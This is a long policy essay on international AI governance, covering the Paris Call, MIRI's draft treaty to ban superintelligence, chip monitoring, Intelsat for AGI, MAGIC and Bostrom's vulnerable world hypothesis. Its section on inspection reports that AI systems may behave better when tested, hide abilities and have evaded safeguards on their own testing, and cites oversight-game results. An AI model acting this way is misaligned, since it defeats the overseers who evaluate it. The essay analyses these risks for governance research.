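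On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered governments and companies for the Paris Call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six countries and ten AI companies were among the first signatories. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, but not Google or Meta. By 23 November Macron claimed 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The US Treasury Secretary attended the meeting, but neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories.

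The developers promised to disclose known risks, help qualified outsiders evaluate their models and set up ways to shut the models down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm and to give whistleblowers secure channels. All sides agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results and to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

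These are useful promises, and outside evaluators could check most of them. But the French announcement included neither a timetable nor sanctions, as Libnanews noted in *International security of the AI* (2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call lacked means of enforcement, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Opponents of a central body could also quote the official text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which declares that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone.

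At a summit on AI safety held by the UN and Barbados in Bridgetown on 23 November, Guterres asked states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries to carry these out. He wants states to develop it within a year, with "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*).

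The summit never aimed at a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Guterres hopes countries will use comparable tests and common terms, but he said he did not assume one model would suit every country, WAM (2026) reported. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline. Berliner Zeitung found no sign of a commitment from Washington or Beijing.

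Two remarks at Bridgetown suggest how an inspectorate might get some power without those two governments. Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they could sell in a market. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted the right to cut off a model in an emergency to be a condition of buying it. Customers can set such terms without the Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. Barbados has little leverage alone, but the countries behind the Finnish-Norwegian call include several large markets, and a company might accept inspectors to keep selling in all of them. Conditions on sales would not cover a model that its developer kept for internal use, though, and an intelligence explosion could begin with such a model.

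Poorer countries would also want something in return for joining. The nuclear system offered them help with peaceful nuclear technology. The equivalent for AI might be shared pools of chips, which participants proposed at Bridgetown, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), or the fund Guterres wants to start with about $3 billion. No donor has come forward publicly. The help would also be useful for safety, because low-income countries have six teams for responding to AI incidents, while high-income countries have about 500.

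### Inspecting something smarter than the inspectors

Even if the United States and China let inspectors in, the inspectors might be unable to tell whether a system was safe. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand". His government dislikes global bodies, but this worry does not depend on that dislike.

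Unlike plutonium, a capable AI system might change its behaviour when inspected. It might recognise a test and behave better in it than it would in use, or hide an ability that would lead inspectors to restrict it. The leaders who signed the Finnish-Norwegian call noted that AI systems had recently got round the safeguards on their own testing. This problem should grow as AI improves, since a superintelligence could outmatch the whole inspectorate.

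Inspectors can do much of their work without judging the model. They can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether thieves could easily copy the weights, how much computing power a training run used, and whether the shutdown mechanism works during the inspection. Financial auditors do something similar at banks they could not run themselves. This kind of inspection would catch careless and dishonest developers, who may cause most of the danger in the next few years. But if the rules were inadequate for a superhuman system, a developer could follow them, pass every inspection and still release something disastrous.

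Inspectors could also use AI to examine AI, an approach researchers call scalable oversight. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) modelled it as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and estimated how often the overseer would succeed in four games. The paper used a rating scale like the one for chess players, on which a 400-point lead means roughly ten wins for every loss. When the system led by 400 points, the overseer succeeded about 52% of the time in a debate game and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three, one of which involved finding a hidden flaw in computer code. Games are a crude substitute for a real inspection, and better methods may exist, but even the highest of these success rates would be unacceptable in nuclear inspections.

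The inspectorate would therefore work best early on, while people and trusted AI tools could still follow what the systems were doing, so it would need to exist by then. The IAEA opened in 1957, three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it, and Christoph expects his organisation to take five to seven years to become fully operational. The essay in IPS Journal gives the more hopeful example of the International Energy Agency, which governments set up quickly after the 1973 oil shock, though that agency did not have to inspect its members' most secret laboratories.

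A stronger answer is to put the burden of proof on the developer. A drug manufacturer has to produce convincing evidence before regulators approve a medicine, so the regulators do not have to invent the medicine themselves or understand everything it does in the body. An AI developer would likewise have to explain to the inspectors why its system was safe, and an explanation they could not follow would count as a failure.

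That answer works only if someone has the power to block a system's release. A body like the IAEA can report that it was unable to confirm a system's safety, but it cannot stop the release, so governments would have to agree beforehand on what happens after such a report. If AI keeps improving faster than the methods for checking it, inspectors would eventually have to write one about every frontier model. If member governments blocked release each time, the inspectorate would in effect be enforcing a ban on new frontier models.

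## The case for a body that forbids superintelligence

Some researchers think a central body should start by banning superintelligence, because its first duty is to prevent a singularity until people know how to make one safe. Their proposals therefore concern the time before a singularity. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They released it in November 2025, and it appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

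### The argument for a worldwide ban

Engineers train an AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Training produces up to trillions of numbers, and nobody understands these well enough to explain why the model did something or to give it a chosen goal. Developers also haven't solved easier problems, such as stopping users from talking a model out of its safeguards. Scher and colleagues conclude from this that developers are not on course to control a superintelligence, and they expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people would get no second attempt at solving them.

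Scher and colleagues don't claim to prove this, and experts disagree about it. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task, while most put the chance lower. They reply that regulators in fields such as nuclear power act on far smaller risks, so even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a ban. That argument is persuasive if the ban would remove most of the risk.

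An uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger people everywhere, whoever built it, so a ban could fail completely the first time anyone broke it. This makes preventing superintelligence harder than controlling nuclear weapons. People generally credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired them.

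A partial ban would delay superintelligence only briefly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would reach the American level in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Some AI companies hope that early AGI could solve the alignment problem, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that any system capable of solving it may already be dangerous. This is a good reason not to rely on the plan, though it doesn't show that the plan would fail.

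### Who would run the ban

The draft treaty creates an Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China and decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council tracks chips, approves training and proposes changes to the limits. Its Director-General can change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Other states can join and suggest amendments, but they have no vote unless the Council admits them as members.

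With so few decision-makers, the body could change its rules quickly. But either power could also block an inspection of its own suspected secret site, because the Council must agree before inspectors can visit. The draft therefore relies on American and Chinese intelligence services, which would each receive everything the technical body knew and make their own checks. The OECD's rule of "consensus minus one" would not solve the problem, because with two members it would leave the accuser to decide alone.

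### The limits on training

Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code, data and planned compute, uses only approved methods, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
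| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit is low by current standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, trained in 2024, used about three times that much compute. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter guide to the draft. People could keep using all these models, but could not train them much further.

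That exemption was safer in 2025 than it is now. Scher and colleagues wanted the ban in place before AI could do much of AI research, and thought it was not obvious that the models of August 2025 could. METR has since attributed most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI. If METR is right, inspectors would also have to check what existing models were working on. Scher and colleagues warn that such checks become harder as models improve, and might become impossible.

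### Finding and watching the chips

The draft requires states to declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster that size would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the upper limit in under three hours, so inspectors would have to watch it continuously.

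Inspectors would start with the largest sites, monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips from the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth and those above 100 by the hundredth. Scher and colleagues expect that finding the smallest would take two years, although their treaty text gives states only 120 days to register them all. Owners could keep their chips, but would have to move small clusters into monitored buildings.

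Large data centres are hard to hide because they give off heat and need heavy power lines. A single H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home. Satellites are much less useful for finding a few hundred chips, so the authorities would need sales records, interviews and informants. Smugglers may already have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, by the draft's estimate.

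New chips would be easier to track than existing ones because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors used for AI, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared site, and members could not normally sell chips to states outside the treaty.

After finding a cluster, inspectors would need to know whether it was training a new model or running an old one. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running does, so inspectors could fit cables too slow for training. They could also measure power use, install cameras and rerun a sample of the declared work to check the results. The draft requires owners to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot verify. Controls built into the chips might eventually replace many visits, but Scher and colleagues think these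 need another two to five years of development.

### Why a fixed limit would not last

The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The treaty would stop that growth, but it would also have to deal with algorithmic progress, the discovery of methods that achieve the same result with less compute.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train with today's methods, a thousand times the upper limit. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, training the model would take 10²⁷ ÷ rᵗ FLOP after t years.

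| Years after signing | FLOP needed if it falls threefold a year | FLOP needed if it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 × 10²³ |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²² |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10²³ | 6.0 × 10²⁰ |

At the threefold rate, the compute needed to train the dangerous model falls below the upper limit after 6.3 years and below the lower limit after 10.5. At the sixfold rate, this takes 3.9 and 6.4 years. Once it is below the lower limit, anyone with 16 H100s could train the model within about a week and would not have to report it.

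The technical body could keep lowering the limits, but it would then have to monitor ever smaller computers. After four years at the threefold rate, a fifth of one H100, roughly the power of a good home computer, could do what sixteen H100s do today. At the sixfold rate, that would take about two and a half years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year, so even at the threefold rate, the cost of training a given model falls almost fourfold each year.

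Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate, but the true rate is very uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 tests into a single score for each model's capability, C. They related it to training compute, F, by the formula

C = k log F + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each of which used the same methods at different sizes. The average was 0.168, while b rose by about 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) a year, or about six. One family alone would give a factor of four and another a factor of twenty, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

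A limit on compute might itself slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives partly extrapolated evidence that two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it is trained on. Both save more compute in larger training runs, so developers kept below 10²⁴ FLOP might gain less from such discoveries than past trends suggest.

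### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would not rely on that. They point out that progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, or roughly two years of average progress. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on ways of spreading training across many small sites. The technical body would allow some of this research under supervision and ban the rest. Members could not fund, teach or publish the banned research.

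Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could get asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a new approach to AI might need only a few of them and some ordinary computers. The limits on research are probably the hardest part of the treaty to verify, and the worked example shows that the limits on compute depend on them.

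American law offers a precedent. Since 1946 it has treated information about designing nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it. But the government controlled most of that knowledge when the law took effect, whereas private companies and universities around the world already know how to train AI.

### Responding to violations

If one member accused another of cheating, the accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, including launching cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres, even in a country that had never joined. A state could leave the treaty after a year's notice, but would first have to hand over or disable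 its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

These threats are believable against a small country, but less so against the United States or China, because an air strike would mean attacking a nuclear power. Rivals would also need time to respond, and faster training would give them less of it. If a dangerous model took 10²⁷ FLOP, training it in a data centre with 100,000 H100s would take nearly four months. After two years of sixfold annual improvement, it would take about three days.

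### Cost, secrecy and abuse

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the ban would give up useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. They answer that people could keep today's models and go on developing specialised AI, for example for medicine. Whether the ban is worth these losses depends on how likely extinction is without it. A 10% chance would justify almost any economic cost, but a one-in-100,000 chance amounts to about 80,000 expected deaths among people now alive, and a long delay to medical progress could cause more deaths than that. Counting future generations would greatly strengthen the case for a ban.

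Critics can also object that the treaty would fail to catch a secret project. The draft allows lighter physical inspection of sensitive military and intelligence sites, where a government would probably hide one. Scher and colleagues rely on spies and whistleblowers to detect what inspectors miss. They admit that leaders might have to choose between the risk that someone is secretly building superintelligence and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build it themselves.

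The powers needed to find such a project could be abused. Governments would monitor researchers and restrict what they published, and an authoritarian government might use these powers against its opponents. Scher and colleagues reply that without a ban, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a far worse concentration of power. They suggest narrow legal authority, control by several countries and public reporting as safeguards.

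Those safeguards are weakest where the draft allows force. A member with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project could attack first, and the Council would review the attack afterward. But the Council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself, while a country outside the Council could not. An independent court would be a better judge, though neither power seems likely to accept one.

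### The missing political will

Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would work technically if governments adopted it immediately, but say governments do not yet have the political will. They suggest the United States and China could begin with a joint promise not to use AI to attack each other's power grids and hospitals. Later steps would include exchanging information on large training runs and holding trial inspections. MIRI argues that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a near miss.

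ControlAI, a non-profit, is campaigning for a global body that forbids superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, its founder, Miotti (2026), calls on the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate a treaty with other countries. He notes that Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, both called for a prohibition in 2025. More than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have also asked for binding limits, though some may not want a complete ban.

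Miotti defends the idea by noting that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That is encouraging evidence that countries with the bomb can refrain from using it. But a ban on superintelligence would have to stop anyone from building one at all, and nuclear treaties have not stopped every country from building bombs. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, also favours postponing such machines until they are safe, but history makes him doubt that people would resist the power they offer.

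### An AI that enforces the delay

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, also doubts that people could stop the technology, and proposes that an AI stop it instead. His *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) describes a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. He developed the idea in a 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*. The AI Nanny would prevent dangerous technology, help end disease and poverty, and avoid anything a strong majority of people would oppose. It would not quickly make itself more intelligent, and would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

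Goertzel thinks governments are too slow to supervise technology that keeps speeding up. He believes an AI Nanny could act in time and would be much easier to build than a safe superintelligence that kept rewriting itself. He says it would "sort of" require a world government. Either the most powerful governments would have to cooperate, or one group would have to install the machine without asking everyone else.

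The obvious objection to the AI Nanny is that it would need most of the powers it is meant to keep other machines from having. It would be smarter than people, watch everyone and be able to overrule any government, which would make it a singleton in Bostrom's sense. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making an AI Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence.

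Goertzel replies that the AI Nanny would have no reason to abandon its original goals, because the desire for power belongs to human psychology, not to intelligence in general. He assumes that its designers could write those goals in explicitly. He concedes that this might be much harder if they didn't understand the system well, which is how Scher and colleagues describe today's AI. He answers "Oops" to the possibility that people might find a fatal flaw after switching the system on and be unable to correct it.

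### When the ban would end

Goertzel chose 200 years for convenience. The draft treaty has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think the ban might need to last for decades. They suggest lifting it once researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls against misuse, and might want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first.

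The first condition would be difficult to meet under the ban. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in very capable systems, but researchers would mostly have to work with old or small ones. Success with those would be limited evidence about a superintelligence. Lifting the ban would presumably also require the consent of both the United States and China, so either country could keep it in place indefinitely.

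The last condition they suggest is a cautious AI project under worldwide monitoring. If states must eventually build superintelligence together, they could also start the joint project now instead of imposing a long ban.

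## The case for one joint project that builds superintelligence and governs it

Supporters of a joint project expect someone to build AGI, and they worry that whoever builds it first may end up governing the world. If they are right, choosing who builds AGI also means choosing who rules, and states should make that choice together in advance. Most of their proposals cover the period before and during a singularity, but Nick Bostrom's argument for strong global governance could also justify a permanent authority.

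### From the first AGI project to world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, argues that the project's board would control its AGI, an intelligence explosion would follow, the project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and the board would end up governing the world.

The board's control over the AGI depends on alignment, but solving alignment would not guarantee it. Developers could write rules telling the AGI to refuse certain orders, including the board's. Forethought expects boards to keep final authority because someone has to settle unclear cases and change the rules later. The board could also lose control if the engineers who train the AGI secretly made it loyal to themselves.

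Whether the project gains a decisive advantage depends partly on the speed of the intelligence explosion. Scher and colleagues estimated that a Chinese company could reach the American level in about six months if American companies stopped. A six-month lead is modest at the ordinary pace of progress, but if the leader's technology advanced ten times as fast, it would make five years' worth of progress in that time. At a hundred times the ordinary pace, it would make fifty years' worth.

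The explosion must also last. If AI research ran out of improvements after three years' worth of progress, rivals would soon reach the same level and most of the lead would disappear. The explosion must also happen mainly inside the project. If it needed better chips too, the Dutch and Taiwanese governments could demand a share while the leader still depended on their machines and factories.

History gives some reason to doubt that a technical lead brings political control. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not disarm or govern the Soviet Union. A superintelligent project would also face rivals that already have nuclear weapons, and it would need to find or disable their hidden missiles and submarines before anyone could respond. That may be possible. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), quotes a former commander of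 the US Pacific Fleet, who said the navy could at one time identify individual Soviet submarines and knew exactly where they were.

Forethought gives no probability for the whole sequence. Someone who gave each of the four steps even odds, assuming the earlier ones had happened, would put it at about 6%. That is high enough to plan for, though other outcomes are much more likely.

Forethought thinks governments should lead the project from the start, since they would otherwise seize it from a private company hastily and without involving other countries. If a company stayed independent, a few large shareholders might rule the world, or a chief executive who had outwitted the board.

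A coalition of governments is more likely than a single government to end up ruling the world. It would have more military power, could control the whole supply chain for chips, and would leave fewer strong states outside to resist it. Forethought's remedy therefore makes world government more likely, though Forethought hopes that such a government would be less dangerous.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how well the members restrain one another. As an invented example, suppose a national project had a 20% chance of dominating the world and a 50% chance of becoming a dictatorship if it did. The overall chance of a world dictatorship would be 10%. If a coalition had a 30% chance of dominating but only a 20% chance of then becoming a dictatorship, the overall chance would be 6%. If its members restrained one another less well, and the chance of dominance turning into dictatorship was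 40%, the overall chance would be 12%, higher than with the national project.

### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill designed such a coalition in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it Intelsat for AGI, after the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Like *AGI and World Government*, the proposal is work in progress from a line of research that Forethought does not plan to pursue further. MacAskill is sure that many of the details are wrong.

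Nine countries would found the project. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already have arrangements for sharing secrets, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to making advanced chips. Other countries and very large companies could join by investing, but the companies would get no vote. The United States would hold a narrow majority of the votes, but major decisions would need wider agreement.

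Taiwan would not be a founder, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join. But the coalition's strength is supposed to come partly from controlling the chip supply chain. Unless Taiwan joined later or signed a separate agreement, the founders would lack TSMC, the supplier they needed most.

Members would agree not to train models with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project without the project's permission. To get permission, a developer would have to accept oversight showing that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. Only the project would then have the means to start an intelligence explosion, though companies could still build other kinds of AI. With no rival close behind, the project could pause for months at a dangerous point.

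This distinction may be hard to enforce. One summary in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought's overview of the notes, suggests restricting AI's research abilities while promoting useful ones such as forecasting, but its author is unsure whether that is technically feasible. A model that writes good software can already do part of AI research, as Claude does at Anthropic.

The compute limit, like the limits in the draft treaty, would have to fall as methods improved. At the threefold and sixfold rates used earlier, a model that needs ten times the limit today would need less than the limit in about one to two years. A joint project would therefore need much of the same verification as the inspectorate and the ban.

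The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AGI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts because it would give the project a large enough lead to slow down later. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if the trend continues, and governments might refuse to spend ten times that. They would also want results for their money, so the project might not slow down when it could.

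Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they stopped training frontier models and did not attack members. They could buy restricted access to the project's AI and trade in products made with it. Members would also promise to give these countries a fair share of newly valuable resources and not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused these conditions would lose all AI-related trade.

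Countries in good standing would also share a tenth of the project's equity, half of it divided equally and half by population. If every country took part, India would get about 0.9% of the equity, although it has more than a sixth of the world's people. The United States would hold 52%, though it would have to invest in proportion. If the project automated most of the world's work, even a small share could be worth a great deal to a poor country.

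### Why countries might join

The United States would give up some control, but it would share the cost, gain access to foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Forethought also thinks the best American researchers might be more willing to work for a project with international checks than for a purely national one.

The other countries could put pressure on the United States as well. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that make advanced chips, and large markets could refuse American AI. Allies could also build a competing system together. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) argues for a consortium of countries other than the United States and China, modeled on the European aircraft manufacturer. Such threats seem unlikely today, but governments might act differently if they expected to lose all their power within a few years.

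Forethought thinks the United States is more likely to agree if its leaders expect an intelligence explosion than if they think AI will matter about as much as electricity did. It also thinks leaders are more likely to hold the second view. But leaders who expected an explosion would also have a stronger motive to keep the prize for themselves. As the earlier power-sharing example showed, a state nearly certain to win will demand nearly everything. The best time to agree is probably when leaders take an explosion seriously but still doubt that they would win alone.

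The other founders have reason to join because, if the United States is going to build AGI anyway, staying out would leave them with almost no influence over it. MacAskill also considers a project run by the UN, which would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but he thinks it would be less feasible and more vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council.

### What the original Intelsat shows

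Intelsat grew out of the Cold War. In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race. They suggested a moon landing and a global satellite network. Congress created a company called COMSAT in 1962 to build the network with other countries, and Intelsat's first members signed an interim agreement in 1964. Intelsat launched its first satellite the next year and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

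Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which advocates the model, explains how this happened so quickly. The American government decided not to negotiate through the UN or with developing countries at first, because it feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays and that poorer states would insist on one vote each. The United States got 60.1% of the votes but had to promise its partners a new agreement later. That agreement took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40% and ended COMSAT's management after a transition.

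Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, and the Soviet rival, Intersputnik, stayed small. Intelsat also influenced which technology won. The telephone company AT&T wanted satellites in medium orbits, mainly to serve rich countries. The American government chose satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, which work with cheaper ground stations and could serve poor countries too. Competition from other satellites and fibre-optic cables later weakened Intelsat, and its members privatised it in 2001.

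This is good evidence that the United States will sometimes share a strategic technology it could have built alone. It is much weaker evidence about AGI, because the American government controlled every American rocket in the 1960s, whereas private companies now own most of the chips and build the leading models. The United States also depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, which improves the allies' bargaining position but could slow negotiations.

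Military use is a more serious problem. Armed forces built their own secret satellites without endangering Intelsat, but a separate military AGI would break the monopoly the plan depends on. Intelsat's renegotiation may not be repeatable either. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States was trading later influence for control at the start. An AGI project's lead might grow instead, and Forethought concedes that this might make the United States less willing to make that trade.

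### MAGIC and the CERN model

The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), proposed in a 2023 paper of the same name by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, would be the only institution in the world with the right to develop advanced AI. It would have a stricter monopoly than Intelsat for AGI and would develop AI much more slowly. Its member states would order cloud-computing companies to block outside training runs above a set limit. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the one in Intelsat for AGI. *Taking control*, another 2023 proposal, makes MAGIC part of a wider plan with a global cap on compute, so that MAGIC would not have to race anyone.

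MAGIC's researchers would start with systems about as capable as existing ones and try to make versions they could prove safe. They would move on to slightly more capable systems only if they succeeded. The first products would be specialised scientific tools, such as tools for finding medicines, and MAGIC could share them with all its members at little cost. General AI would come later, if the researchers judged it safe enough.

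To succeed, the plan needs a kind of proof that nobody yet knows how to produce. If nobody ever produced it, the ban would in practice be permanent, though MAGIC would still run a laboratory. Safety research could also create new dangers. If MAGIC found a way to get the same abilities from a smaller model, someone who stole the method could apply it to a larger one. Hausenloy and colleagues discuss this risk, but they leave aside whether states would ever agree to the plan.

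Many people prefer to compare a joint project with CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954. Chatham House, a British research institute, traces CERN to leading scientists, including Niels Bohr, who lobbied those governments after the Second World War. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came near, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

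People use the label "CERN for AI" for very different things. Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes a European project that could compete in the market for large models. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes a decentralised network, also called a "CERN for AI", for sharing computing power, data and researchers. Neither would have authority over anyone else's AI.

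| | Intelsat for AGI | MAGIC | CERN-style laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may develop frontier AI | The project's contractors, and others with permission | MAGIC alone | Anyone |
| Limit on outside training | 10²⁷ FLOP without permission | About 10²⁴ FLOP | None |
| Founders | Nine countries | Ideally the United States, China and others | The states that pay for it |
| Pace | Faster at first, then slower when necessary | Slow, with proof of safety at each stage | Depends on funding |

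CERN never had to forbid others to build a giant particle collider, because hardly anyone else could afford one. Several companies can already afford to build frontier AI, so a joint laboratory would be just another competitor unless rival projects were banned. CERN also publishes its results, which would be reckless for a project trying to keep superintelligence under control. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* similarly objects that the versions that would do most for safety would require a pause and a merger of all the companies, which are probably unrealistic.

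### The argument for a permanent authority

Intelsat for AGI and rival proposals are mainly about who should build the technology. Bostrom gives a reason to want a strong authority long after it is built. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been good for humanity and some have been mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. By luck, nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make. If anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery, no government could have kept its cities safe.

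Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless people change how they govern the world. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. At present, police cannot reliably stop every small group, and no institution can reliably settle the most dangerous disputes between states. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

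A central body could help most with disputes between states. Suppose a new weapon let whoever struck first escape retaliation. Each state would have a reason to strike, even though all would be safer if none did. An authority above them could ban the weapon and inspect every country for it. Bostrom sees a similar problem in a race to superintelligence, where the front-runner may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to a more reckless rival.

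Bostrom doubts that states would act in time if they waited until the danger was obvious. During the Cold War, both sides knew that nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, yet decades of negotiation achieved only limited disarmament. An intelligence explosion would leave less time. If it brought a century's worth of inventions in ten years, any dangerous ones would also arrive ten times as fast.

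The case for making the authority permanent is that there may never be a defence against some inventions. People would then need protection for as long as the knowledge of how to make them survived, and an interim body would protect people only until its term ended.

This is the best argument for a permanent authority, but it supports much less than a full world government. The authority would need to prevent disasters that could devastate civilisation, and states could keep control of almost everything else. The argument also doesn't favour a joint project over a single superpower, which Bostrom says would meet the need if it could impose order on everyone else in an emergency. Anyone who prefers a coalition needs a separate reason, such as the danger of dictatorship.

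Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. He stresses that other considerations could outweigh it, such as the danger of a bad world government that nobody could replace. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

### Leaks and bureaucracy

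Every government in a joint project is another possible source of leaks. The original Intelsat gave its members free access to all its inventions and technical data, which an AGI project could not safely do. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the nature of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, stayed secret from 1942 to 1946, although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But the Soviet Union had spies inside the project and learned its secrets. Bostrom adds that without the spies, the Soviet Union would still have built a bomb within another year or two.

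A single project would at least give thieves fewer targets than several competing ones. MacAskill also proposes dividing the encrypted model among the founders, so that no one government could use it alone. Researchers who left could still take the ideas behind the model with them. One defector could end the project's lead if it depended on a few discoveries, but the lead could survive some leaks if it came mainly from the project's enormous supply of chips.

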